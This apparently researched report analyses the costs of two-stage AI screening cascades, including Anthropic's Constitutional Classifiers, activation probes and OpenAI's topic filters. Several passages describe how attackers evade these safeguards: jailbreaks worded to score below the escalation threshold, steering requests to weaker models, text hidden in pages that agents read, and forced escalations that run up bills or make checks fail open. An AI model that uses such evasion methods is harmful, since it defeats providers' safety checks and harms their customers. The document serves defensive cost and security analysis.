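# Cheap screening models in front of expensive AI models: costs and weaknesses under attack

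## What are screening cascades, and who attacks them?

In a screening cascade, a small, cheap AI model handles every request first and passes on only those it cannot settle to a large, expensive model. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use cascades for two purposes. A *safety cascade* decides whether a request or an answer is harmful, such as a request for help breaking into a company's network. A *serving cascade* saves money on ordinary work by having a cheap model answer first and using a more expensive one only if that answer looks weak. Both assume that most traffic is easy to handle and that a cheap model can identify the rest.

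### What a request costs

Each run of a large language model costs more than a run of ordinary software because the model repeats a huge calculation for every token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. A large model has many billions of weights, which are numbers set during training. For each token, it performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so a model that uses a hundred times as many weights needs about a hundred times the arithmetic. Providers charge accordingly. OpenAI charges one rate for input tokens and another for output tokens, with a discount for input it has already processed and stored.

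Output costs more than input because a model reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass but writes its answer one token at a time. The parallel pass keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. When the model writes, each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to load the model's weights from memory again at every step. Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, found that on two small open models, one output token used 750 to 850 times the energy of one input token under efficient serving software. However, they ran one request at a time. Commercial services process many users' requests together, so that one loading of the weights serves all of them, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains. This makes each output token much cheaper, so the energy ratio can't be used to estimate prices.

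Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, split the energy of a request into a fixed part, mostly for reading the prompt, and a part that grows with each of the N output tokens:

E(N) = E_fixed + N × E_step

In one test, a very small model handled 16 requests at once, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Raising the output from 10 tokens to 512 increased the energy used by the whole batch from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. Each output step therefore used about 9.4 joules, on top of a fixed 1.1 kilojoules that didn't depend on output length. With ten tokens of output, the fixed part made up over nine tenths of the energy. A screening model also reads a lot and writes only a word or two, so its energy use depends almost entirely on how long the prompts are.

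Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Anthropic released this small model in October 2026 and describes it as suited to high-volume work such as classification and routing. Frontier models, the most capable and most expensive ones available at a given time, cost far more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 and $40, eighty times as much. The spread at OpenAI was similar in September 2026, when GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50 and GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50.

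A request with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 2.8 cents on Fable 5.2 and 0.035 cents on Haiku 5.5. If Haiku 5.5 only reads the input and returns a ten-token verdict, the price is about 0.01 cents, less than half a percent of what the Fable answer costs. These are list prices, which include the provider's margin, so a provider that screens on its own hardware pays only for the computation. Haiku 5.5 also costs five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens, which lowers the price ratio between the two models from eighty to sixteen.

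### One request through a safety cascade

A network administrator might ask which commands will show the office machines that still run an outdated, vulnerable program. The request is harmless, but an attacker might ask the same thing. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind chose cyber misuse as the test case for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* partly because harmful prompts in that field closely resemble common and useful defensive ones.

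Their first stage is an activation probe, a very small classifier that computes a score from the internal numbers a model produces while processing text. The cascade compares this score with two thresholds. A request that scores at or below the lower threshold counts as harmless and goes through, while one that scores at or above the upper threshold counts as harmful. If the score falls between the thresholds, the cascade escalates the request to a full language model with an instruction to classify it. The administrator's question might well fall in this range. The larger model would then classify it as harmless, and the administrator would get an answer after a slightly longer wait.

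A cascade lowers the cost of checking requests but not of answering them. The answering model has to read the prompt anyway, and the probe reuses the numbers it computes while reading, so the probe adds almost no cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every request with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. A provider can also use a small, separate language model for the first check. This model has to read the text itself, so it costs more than a probe, but still little compared with a frontier model.

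A system can send a flagged query to a model that can do less damage, so the user still gets an answer instead of a refusal. In most Claude applications, when safeguards flag a query to Fable 5.2, Anthropic sends cybersecurity queries to an older model, Opus 4.8, and biology queries to Opus 5.

### One request through a serving cascade

Suppose a customer asks a company's chatbot to explain a clause in a rental contract. In a serving cascade, the cheap model writes an answer first, and a decision module estimates how likely that answer is to be good. If the estimate clears a threshold, the customer sees the cheap model's answer. Otherwise the request goes to a stronger model and the company pays for both attempts, which at the prices above comes to 2.835 cents instead of 0.035.

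*When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) describes several ways to build the decision module. The most common is a separate lightweight language model that scores the answer. Other designs ask the cheap model to state its confidence, put the same question to it several times to see whether the answers agree, or compare the probability it gave its first token with the probabilities of the alternatives. These methods are all cheap, but they rely on a weaker model than the expensive one to guess how good the answer is.

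A router picks one model based on the request, and only that model runs. The company never pays for two answers, but the router has to judge difficulty from the question alone, and short questions can be very hard. According to Sun and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry uses a language model as a router to choose between small, fast models and GPT-5, while the open-source tool Cascadeflow runs a cheap model first and checks its output. They also note that people often use "router" and "cascade" interchangeably. The distinction matters for security because an attacker has only one component to mislead in a router, whereas in a serving cascade the request's destination depends on both the cheap model's answer and the check on that answer.

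Serving cascades and routers don't check whether a request is harmful. Anthropic's fallback to Opus is a mixed case because a safety check determines which model answers.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Every cascade turns a score into a decision using a threshold that somebody has to choose. In an invented example, a screening model gives each of 10,000 requests a score between 0 and 1, and 100 of the requests are harmful. With a single threshold at 0.5, the model catches 90 of the harmful requests and misses 10 (false negatives). It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless requests (false positives). That is only 2% of the harmless requests, but it makes up more than two thirds of the 288 flags because harmless requests are so much more common.

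Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Adding a second stage can reduce both. In the last row of the table, the screening model decides requests that score 0.3 or below, or 0.8 or above, and a larger model decides the rest, wrongly flagging 30 harmless requests and passing 2 harmful ones.

| Setting | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests passed | Requests sent to the larger model |
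|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.3 | 990 | 3 | 0 |
| One threshold at 0.5 | 198 | 10 | 0 |
| One threshold at 0.8 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Two thresholds, 0.3 and 0.8 | 50 | 5 | 997 |

In this example, the first stage passes about 10% of requests to the larger model. This share is called the escalation rate. The results are better than the screening model could achieve alone at the middle setting. Kramár and colleagues report a cascade with an escalation rate of 8%.

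Of the five harmful requests that get through, three scored below 0.3. The larger model never received them, so improving it would not catch them. The operator could lower the bottom threshold to 0.1, but many more harmless requests would then fall into the middle band, raising the bill. The operator must judge how much weight each type of error deserves for the service. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the error rates, and gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic.

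The decision module in a serving cascade can make two kinds of error. It can accept a bad answer, which then reaches the customer, or reject a good one, in which case the company pays for an unnecessary second answer.

### From face detection to language models

Screening cascades are older than language models. In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a cascade for detecting faces in images. Simple tests threw out most regions of the image, and slower, more careful tests ran only on what was left. Since most of a typical photograph is not a face, this saved nearly all the work. CascadeBERT later applied the same principle to an earlier generation of language models. In 2023, FrugalGPT applied it to large language models, using a lightweight model to decide when a cheaper model's answer was good enough. Its main result was a cost reduction of up to 98.3% compared with a single strong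 model. Sun and colleagues trace most later serving cascades to FrugalGPT's design.

A screening cascade saves computation because most of its input is easy. For a face detector processing holiday photographs, that stays true because nobody takes them to defeat the detector's first stage. For a public AI service, it can stop being true because anyone who can open an account can change the mix of requests the service receives.

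### What attackers want, and who pays

Sun and colleagues distinguish attackers with an insider's view, who have full access to the small models and the decision rule, from those with an outsider's view, who see only the answers, delays and charges. The insider's view is realistic where a company builds its cascade from open-source parts. Outsiders can still learn something from the delays, since a request that escalates usually takes longer.

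Some attackers want a harmful request to pass unnoticed, so they need the safety cascade to score it below the lower threshold, where no larger model will check it. They may use a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model gives help its safeguards should refuse. With serving cascades and routers, they may also be able to steer the request towards a weaker model that is easier to jailbreak. The attack mainly harms outsiders, such as the owner of a network the attacker then breaks into. The provider's reputation suffers and it may lose a lawsuit, but its computing bill hardly changes.

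Other attackers want to run up costs, so they aim for the middle band or for a cheap answer that the decision module rejects. In the contract example, one needless escalation makes a request about 81 times as expensive. Who pays depends on the billing. An attacker who buys tokens at list price pays for most of the damage, and the provider loses money only on checks it does not bill. A business that offers a free chatbot on its website pays the AI provider for whatever usage its visitors cause. A provider with a free tier or a flat monthly fee also absorbs the extra cost. An attacker can also hide text in a web page or document that somebody else's AI agent will read, and then the agent's owner gets the bill. Security researchers call these attacks denial of wallet.

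The remaining aim is to overload capacity that all users share, with money secondary. An operator who expects a tenth of requests to escalate will buy hardware for roughly that many. If an attacker adds 1,000 requests to the 10,000 in the table, all scoring between 0.3 and 0.8, traffic grows by a tenth but the load on the larger model doubles. Legitimate users face delays and failed requests, and the operator loses customers or has to buy spare hardware. Sun and colleagues compare the effect, at scale, to a denial-of-service attack, which knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic.

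When a safety cascade is overloaded, it must also either block or allow requests it cannot finish checking. Blocking them, or failing closed, causes the disruption the attacker wanted. If the system instead fails open and lets them through, an attacker who only meant to overload the second stage also creates a way to bypass it.

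## How much does a cheap first stage save on ordinary traffic?

In a two-stage cascade, every request pays for the first stage, and only the escalated ones also pay for the second. Let c1 and c2 be the costs of running each stage on one request, and let e be the escalation rate. Then N requests cost N × c1 for the first stage and e × N × c2 for the second. Dividing by N gives the average cost per request:

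C = c1 + e × c2

Running the second stage on everything would cost c2 per request, so the cascade is cheaper if e is below 1 − c1/c2. When the first stage costs a third as much as the second, the cascade saves money as long as fewer than two thirds of requests escalate. But it can cut the bill by at most a factor of three, because the first stage runs on every request. If the first stage costs almost nothing, C is close to e × c2, and an escalation rate of 5% cuts the bill by a factor of about 20.

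The value of c2 has to be the average cost of the requests that reach the second stage. If long conversations escalate more often than short ones, an average over all traffic will underestimate c2.

The same formula covers serving cascades, where c1 and c2 are the costs of the two answers. In the rental contract example, the cheap answer cost 0.035 cents and the expensive one 2.8 cents. If a fifth of requests escalate, the average cost is 0.035 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.595 cents, which is 79% less than the cost of sending every request to the expensive model. A router that sends the same fifth to the expensive model produces only one answer per request, so its average is 0.588 cents. The difference is tiny because the cheap answer costs so little. The other examples in this section are safety cascades, where both stages only run safety checks.

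### Why the first stage can raise many false alarms

When a safety classifier refuses whatever it flags, each false positive turns away a user who did nothing wrong. A provider can tolerate that for perhaps one request in a thousand, so it must set a high threshold, and the classifier misses more of the harmful requests. If the classifier sends flagged requests to a second stage instead of refusing them, a false positive adds only one second-stage call and a short delay, provided the second stage judges correctly. The provider can therefore set a much lower threshold.

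If the first stage flags a share f1 of harmless requests, and the second stage flags a share f2 of the harmless requests it receives, the cascade refuses f1 × f2 of all harmless requests. With f1 at 10% and f2 at 1%, it refuses one in a thousand.

Recall, the share of harmful requests that a system catches, multiplies in the same way. If the first stage escalates 99% of harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 94%. No second stage can raise that above 99%. It therefore makes sense to push the first stage's recall as close to 100% as possible and accept more false alarms. Nearly every request in ordinary traffic is harmless, so f1 is almost equal to e, and the false alarms add about f1 × c2 to the average cost per request.

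### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on such a system. In 2025 it introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which block jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allows college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals. A language model wrote training examples that followed these rules, and the classifiers learned from them. One classifier read the prompt and another the answer.

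According to Anthropic, this first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested that design further and found that some attacks got through because neither classifier read both the prompt and the answer. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the prompt that produced it. It checks the prompt first, then re-checks the conversation after each new batch of answer tokens. They built it from Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger model than the previous answer classifier, so the whole system cost 50% more than the old pair.

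To bring the cost down, they turned it into a cascade. The new second stage was an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first stage was an internal model about a third of its size and cost. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. About 10% of traffic escalated. Taking the cost of the second stage as 1, the formula gives:

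C = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage contributes 0.333 to this total, or 77%, the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the money goes on the cheap stage because it runs on all traffic. Halving the first stage's price would save 38% of the bill, compared with 12% from halving the escalation rate.

The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from switching to the updated second-stage classifier, which cut the cost by a factor of three on its own. Using two stages accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts (1 divided by 0.433). The published figures are too coarse to explain the gap.

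### How an activation probe works

The first stage accounted for 77% of the cost, so the next step was to find a cheaper one. An activation probe, the kind of classifier that Google also uses for Gemini, needs no separate model.

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. They encode what the model has worked out about the text so far, including, to some extent, whether it is harmful. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

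p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sum inside the brackets is the raw score, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps it to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b using exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, and leaves the model unchanged.

The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this at about 377,000 operations per token for a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights has to process the text from scratch, which takes about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

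Training a probe to judge an answer while the model is still writing takes some care, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may share a harmless opening and differ only later, when one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%, since half the examples with that opening carry the harmful label. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving each token t a different weight in the training error, depending on its raw score z:

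weight of token t = exp(z of t) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Training gives little weight to tokens that the probe scores as harmless, so it doesn't penalise the probe for a low score on a harmless opening. It gives a lot of weight to a confident alarm in a harmless exchange. This matches live use, where a single alarm is enough to interrupt an answer.

During training, the raw scores were also averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. In live use, a running average has the same effect and needs only one stored number. Probes that lacked either measure missed more attacks, and so did probes that read fewer layers.

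The best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break a system's safeguards. It did better than the small classifier from the first stage of the cascade and almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier behind it. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. That would be a serious fault in a single-stage system, but in a first stage it only adds to the escalation rate.

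### The earlier study of re-used computation

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of re-using a model's own computation to recognise prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. They trained classifiers using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. Some of the classifiers were probes. Another shared all of the guarded model's layers except the last, which was copied and retrained to classify prompts. For comparison, they trained separate models of several sizes, which cost between 0.6% and 25% as much to run as the guarded model.

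The retrained layer performed about as well as the separate model that cost 25%. The researchers estimated its cost at about 4%, but their figures for re-used computation are only illustrative because the real costs depend on confidential details of the model. The two better probes performed somewhere between the separate models costing 2% and 9%. One cost only about 0.1%, and the other cost about 3% because the guarded model also has to process a question added to the end of the prompt. One simple probe, which averaged the activations over the whole prompt, did worse than even the smallest separate model. The harmful part of a long prompt may be only a few sentences, which have little effect on the average.

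They then placed each of these in front of the largest and most accurate classifier. With the retrained layer or the cheaper of the two better probes as the first stage, the cascade cost less than a tenth as much as the large classifier alone and detected harmful prompts about as well, or slightly better at some settings. The researchers think it sometimes did better because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage screened out harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged.

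They calculated costs with the same formula as above, but measured the escalation rate only on harmless examples, assuming that harmful prompts make up a negligible share of real traffic. That seems reasonable for ordinary traffic, but the assumption fails when attackers send a large share of the requests.

The detection results come from tests in which nobody attacked these classifiers directly. The red-team prompts came from people who were attacking other Claude models and knew nothing about the probes. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues say that probes might do worse against an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence, partly because they sit inside the model under attack. They also warn that a cascade may allow new attacks, because an attacker then has to fool only the weak first stage.

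### Combining a probe with a separate classifier

In the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe monitors every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

Averaging helps only if the two make different errors. Suppose that each raw score is the correct value plus a random error with variance s², and that the two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their plain average then has variance:

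s² × (1 + ρ) / 2

If both classifiers make identical errors, ρ is 1 and the average is no better than either score alone. If their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and averaging halves the variance. The scores of harmful and harmless exchanges then overlap less, so the operator can catch more attacks without refusing more harmless requests.

In tests on the red-team exchanges, the scores of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Both were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference is probably because the probe works on the guarded model's activations and the classifier works on the text. Together they let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, and they did better than a pair of separate classifiers, which costs more to run. Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weights on the same data they used to report the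 results, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. However, equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the classifier, so the choice of weights can't explain much of the gain.

### What the final system saves

Anthropic ran the final system in the background on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of that traffic. Since the first stage uses almost no compute, the formula gives C = 0.055, which is 7.9 times lower than the earlier cascade's 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues report a roughly eightfold reduction.

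The system would have refused 0.05% of the traffic. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would have sent about 55,000 to the second stage, which would have cleared more than 99% of them and refused 500. If the probe had refused everything above its threshold, it would have refused all 55,000.

The table compares the four systems. The first is Anthropic's later re-implementation of the 2025 design, and its cost is the baseline of 100.

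| System | Relative computing cost | Share of live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities and attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

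The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier and a twenty-ninth as much as the original pair. The saving on the whole service is smaller, because the main model still has to generate the answers. Anthropic says that the classifiers now add roughly 1% to the computation Claude Opus 4 uses, compared with 23.7% for the original system. For every 100 units of computation used to generate answers, the total falls from about 124 to 101, or by 18%.

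Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Compared with the re-implementation in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two middle systems refused less often than the final one.

The last two columns come from red-teaming. Participants tried to obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 1,736 hours of effort in total. They don't give total hours for the other three, only how long the successful attacks took to find:

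- Against the original pair, four attacks worked on all eight questions, after 27 hours of work on average.
- Against the exchange classifier, one attack did so, after 100 hours.
- Against the two-stage cascade, no participant managed all eight, and the five serious vulnerabilities took 33 hours on average. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain, although this took them substantial effort and automated tools.
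- Against the final system, the only serious vulnerability took 30 hours, and it did not work on all eight questions.

These counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the final system were exactly as weak as the two-stage cascade, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about half the time. Even if it were as weak as the original pair, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed four of the eight questions and the reward scheme before testing the last two systems. The cost saving is well established. The tests give no sign that the cheap system is weaker than the expensive ones, but they don't show that it is stronger.

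### A cascade that gives up some recall

The second stage in Anthropic's system is a separate model with more information than the first. A second stage can also be the same model used in a slower mode, but the gain is then less certain. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, describes a cybersecurity model of this kind, alias3-micro, which has about 4 billion weights. Its maker, the Spanish company Alias Robotics, employs Mayoral-Vilches.

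In its fast mode, the model reads a request and a small added component turns its final activations into a probability, without generating any tokens. In its slow mode, the model writes out a verdict. The cascade uses the slow mode only when the fast mode's result is uncertain. On two of the tasks in the paper, the fast mode cost 6% and 10% as much as the slow one. Measured costs mostly followed the formula. One exception cost less than the formula predicted because the slow mode rewrote only the uncertain parts of a record, and another cost more because it had an extra step before every slow call.

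One test used WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The cascade escalated requests that scored between 0.3 and 0.7 and flagged any others that scored above 0.2.

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Requests that needed the slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode only, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | none |
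| Fast mode only, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% | none |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% | about 34% |
| Slow mode for everything | 96.6% | 14.3% | all |

The cascade used the slow mode for only a third of the requests, but it missed about 112 of the 2,000 harmful requests, compared with 69 when the slow mode handled everything. If the fast mode costs 6% to 10% as much as the slow mode here too, the cascade cost 40% to 44% as much as using the slow mode for everything. On a smaller set of 510 requests, all of which were run through all three arrangements, the cascade caught fewer harmful requests than the slow mode and flagged slightly more harmless ones.

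The cascade looks even worse against the second row, where the fast mode alone, with its threshold at 0.2, caught about 22 more harmful requests and raised only about three more false alarms among the 210 harmless ones. The cascade's roughly 750 calls to the slow mode therefore brought very little benefit. An operator shouldn't expect a 34% escalation rate on ordinary traffic, because nine tenths of this test set was harmful and the rest resembled attacks.

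Mayoral-Vilches finds that a cascade, which escalates hard cases from a fast mode to a slow one, is worthwhile when the two modes are about equally good and fail on different cases. When the model reviewed source code for security flaws, the cascade scored 90.2%, against 88.8% for the slow mode and 84.1% for the fast one, and it used the slow mode for 36% of cases. When the task was to recognise refusals, the fast mode was right 96.5% of the time, but the slow mode missed about half of the refusals. Escalating hard cases to the slow mode therefore cost money and lowered the score to 82.3%.

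### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI's first stage has an easier task than Anthropic's. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a fast classifier that only checks whether a conversation is about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a second model reasons about the content, assigns it to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two tiers.

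A topic filter escalates everything on its topics, including a student's question about how viruses copy themselves, so the escalation rate e is at least the share of traffic on those topics. That share could be large on a service with many programmers. In return, attackers have to hide the subject of their request as well as their intent. For Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models, and for Astra, several filters run in parallel, some of them based on activations, and a flag from any one triggers escalation. This raises both the first stage's recall and its escalation rate.

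For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has added another kind of activation classifier that monitors the model while it writes. When the classifier raises an alarm, the system pauses the answer until a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then resumes or blocks it. A false alarm makes the user wait a few moments.

On OpenAI's test set, the GPT-5.6 version of the two-tier system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. OpenAI made this set hard on purpose, with borderline conversations from real traffic, cases its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet encountered, so the system probably misses a smaller share of harmful requests in everyday use.

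Recall multiplies across stages, so the 80.6% for cybersecurity could mean that both stages catch about 90% of what they receive, or that the topic filter is nearly perfect and the reasoning model misses a fifth. In the first case OpenAI would need to improve both stages, while in the second a better filter would achieve almost nothing. OpenAI doesn't give separate recall figures for the two stages. It also doesn't give an escalation rate or a cost, so outsiders can't work out what the topic filter saves.

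## What happens to the cost when attackers send much of the traffic?

Attackers can raise a cascade's cost by sending requests that escalate. Let a be the hostile share, the share of all requests that attackers send. Suppose that every hostile request escalates, while ordinary users' requests, the remaining 1 − a, still escalate at the usual rate e. The average cost per request is then:

C = c1 + e(1 − a) × c2 + a × c2

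Rearranging the terms separates the ordinary cost from the part that attackers add:

C = (c1 + e × c2) + a × (1 − e) × c2

When e is small, each percentage point of hostile traffic adds almost 1% of c2 to the average.

This is a worst case, because attackers who want a harmful answer try to avoid escalation, and attackers who want to run up costs sometimes fail to cause it. If a share h of the hostile requests escalates, the last term of the first formula becomes a × h × c2. Sun and colleagues point out that the two aims can also conflict, because an escalated request reaches a stronger model, which may undo the attack's other effects.

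### Two cascades under attack

The results below are this report's own calculations from the rates that Cunningham and colleagues published, not measurements of a system under attack. They compare Anthropic's two cascades, with the second stage's cost set to 1. In the classifier cascade, a small language model screens all traffic at a third of that cost and escalates 10%. In the probe cascade, the first stage costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5%.

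| Hostile share | Classifier cascade: cost | Multiple of ordinary cost | Probe cascade: cost | Multiple of ordinary cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.433 | 1.0 | 0.055 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.442 | 1.02 | 0.064 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.523 | 1.2 | 0.150 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0.883 | 2.0 | 0.528 | 9.6 |
| 100% | 1.333 | 3.1 | 1.000 | 18.2 |

The probe cascade is cheaper than the classifier cascade whatever share of the traffic attackers send, but its cost rises by a much larger percentage as that share grows. Its average cost doubles when attackers send about 6% of the traffic, while the classifier cascade's doubles at 48%.

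When attackers send more than about 63% of the traffic, more than two thirds of requests escalate to the second stage, and the classifier cascade costs more than running the second stage on every request. The probe cascade never reaches that point because its first stage is nearly free.

The average cost per request understates the rise in the total bill, since attackers add requests to those of ordinary users. Dividing C by 1 − a gives the bill per ordinary request. At a hostile share of 10%, this bill rises from 0.433 to 0.581, or by 34%, for the classifier cascade. For the probe cascade it rises from 0.055 to 0.166, so the operator pays three times as much to serve the same customers.

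*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test for AI safety monitors, estimates that malicious queries make up roughly 8% of traffic in real deployments. If a were 8%, the probe cascade would cost 2.4 times as much per request as usual. However, most of those queries would not escalate, because few would concern the weapons that Anthropic's classifiers cover. But an attacker with a script can send far more than 8% of the traffic.

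### The worst-case multiplier

If attackers sent all the traffic, every request would cost c1 + c2. Dividing this by the ordinary cost gives the largest factor by which the average can grow:

(c1 + c2) / (c1 + e × c2)

Checking a hostile request costs about 3 times as much as checking an average ordinary one in the classifier cascade, and about 18 times as much in the probe cascade. An operator can calculate this ratio without knowing what share of traffic is hostile.

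When the first stage is almost free, the multiplier is close to 1/e, so halving the probe's escalation rate to 2.75% would double the multiplier to 36. A hostile request would still cost the same, and ordinary traffic would cost half as much. A high multiplier means that the bill can far exceed a budget based on ordinary traffic, but it doesn't measure how much money an attacker can waste.

The formula also assumes that hostile and ordinary requests are equally long. If a hostile request is ten times as long, checking it costs roughly ten times as much, and the probe cascade's multiplier rises from 18 to about 180. Capping the length of requests limits this increase.

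A cheaper second stage lowers the cost of each hostile request. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a two-stage check approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the same model runs both stages. It first gives a one-token verdict, and it reasons about the action in writing only if that verdict was to block. The two prompts are identical except for the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all the computation from the first, and an escalation costs little more than the reasoning itself.

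On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. Even if the second stage cost three times as much as the first, attackers could multiply the average cost per prompt by only about 3.2, because a full language model already processes every prompt in the first stage.

### Compared with the frontier model's answer

An eighteenfold rise in the computation used for safety checks matters less if the checks are a small part of the total. Anthropic estimates that its current system adds roughly 1% to Claude Opus 4's computation. If 5.5% of the model's traffic escalates, one second-stage check uses about 18% as much computation as generating the answer (0.01 divided by 0.055). The 18% is approximate because the 1% is rounded.

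For every 100 units of computation spent on answers, the service uses 101 in total on ordinary traffic. It uses 102.7 when attackers send 10% of the traffic, and would use 118 if every request escalated. Forcing an escalation therefore increases the computation for a request by about 17%. An attacker would usually waste more computation by asking for a much longer answer.

In a serving cascade, the second stage is the frontier model, so forced escalations raise the main bill. In the rental contract example, where a fifth of requests escalate, the average cost was 0.595 cents per request. If attackers send 10% of the requests and all of theirs escalate, the average rises by 38%, to 0.819 cents. In the worst case, every request escalates and the average is 2.835 cents, or 4.8 times the original. This multiplier is smaller than the probe cascade's 18, but it applies to the whole bill rather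 than about 1% of it.

### When screening saves the expensive model's work

So far, the frontier model has answered every request, including the hostile ones. A check that blocks a request before the frontier model runs saves the whole cost of the answer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells such filters. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a customer pays only for the filter if it blocks the prompt, but pays for both the filter and the model if it blocks the response.

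At the list prices given earlier, screening a 1,000-token prompt with Haiku 5.5 costs about 0.01 cents, and a 500-token answer from Fable 5.2 costs 2.8 cents. Screening prompts before they reach Fable therefore saves money if the filter blocks more than about one request in 270. During a crude attack, in which most hostile requests are obviously harmful, the filter can save much more than it costs.

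Running the check first makes every user wait for it. Developers can avoid the delay by starting the check and the model at the same time, which is the default in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents. But the model may already have processed tokens or used tools by the time the check blocks a request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends running the check first when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and running them together when speed matters more. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for a separate library of safety checks gives jailbreak detection as an example of a check that runs alongside the model. With that setup, the operator can end up paying for some of the model's work even when the check catches the jailbreak.

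An activation probe can run only after the guarded model has processed the prompt, because it reads the activations that this processing produces. In the example above, reading the prompt accounts for 0.8 of the 2.8 cents, so the operator saves the other 2 cents if the probe raises an alarm at that point and the system stops. With a 10,000-token prompt, reading costs 8 cents and writing still costs 2, so the same alarm saves only a fifth of the total. A separate filter that runs before the model would save nearly all of it, for about 0.1 cents. Long prompts are common in practice. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) note that input makes up the vast majority of the tokens that models process.

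An attacker who wants to run up the operator's costs will avoid requests that the filter blocks. The most expensive requests are those that the first stage escalates and the second stage clears, because the operator then pays for both stages and the frontier model's answer.

### Second-stage capacity and queues

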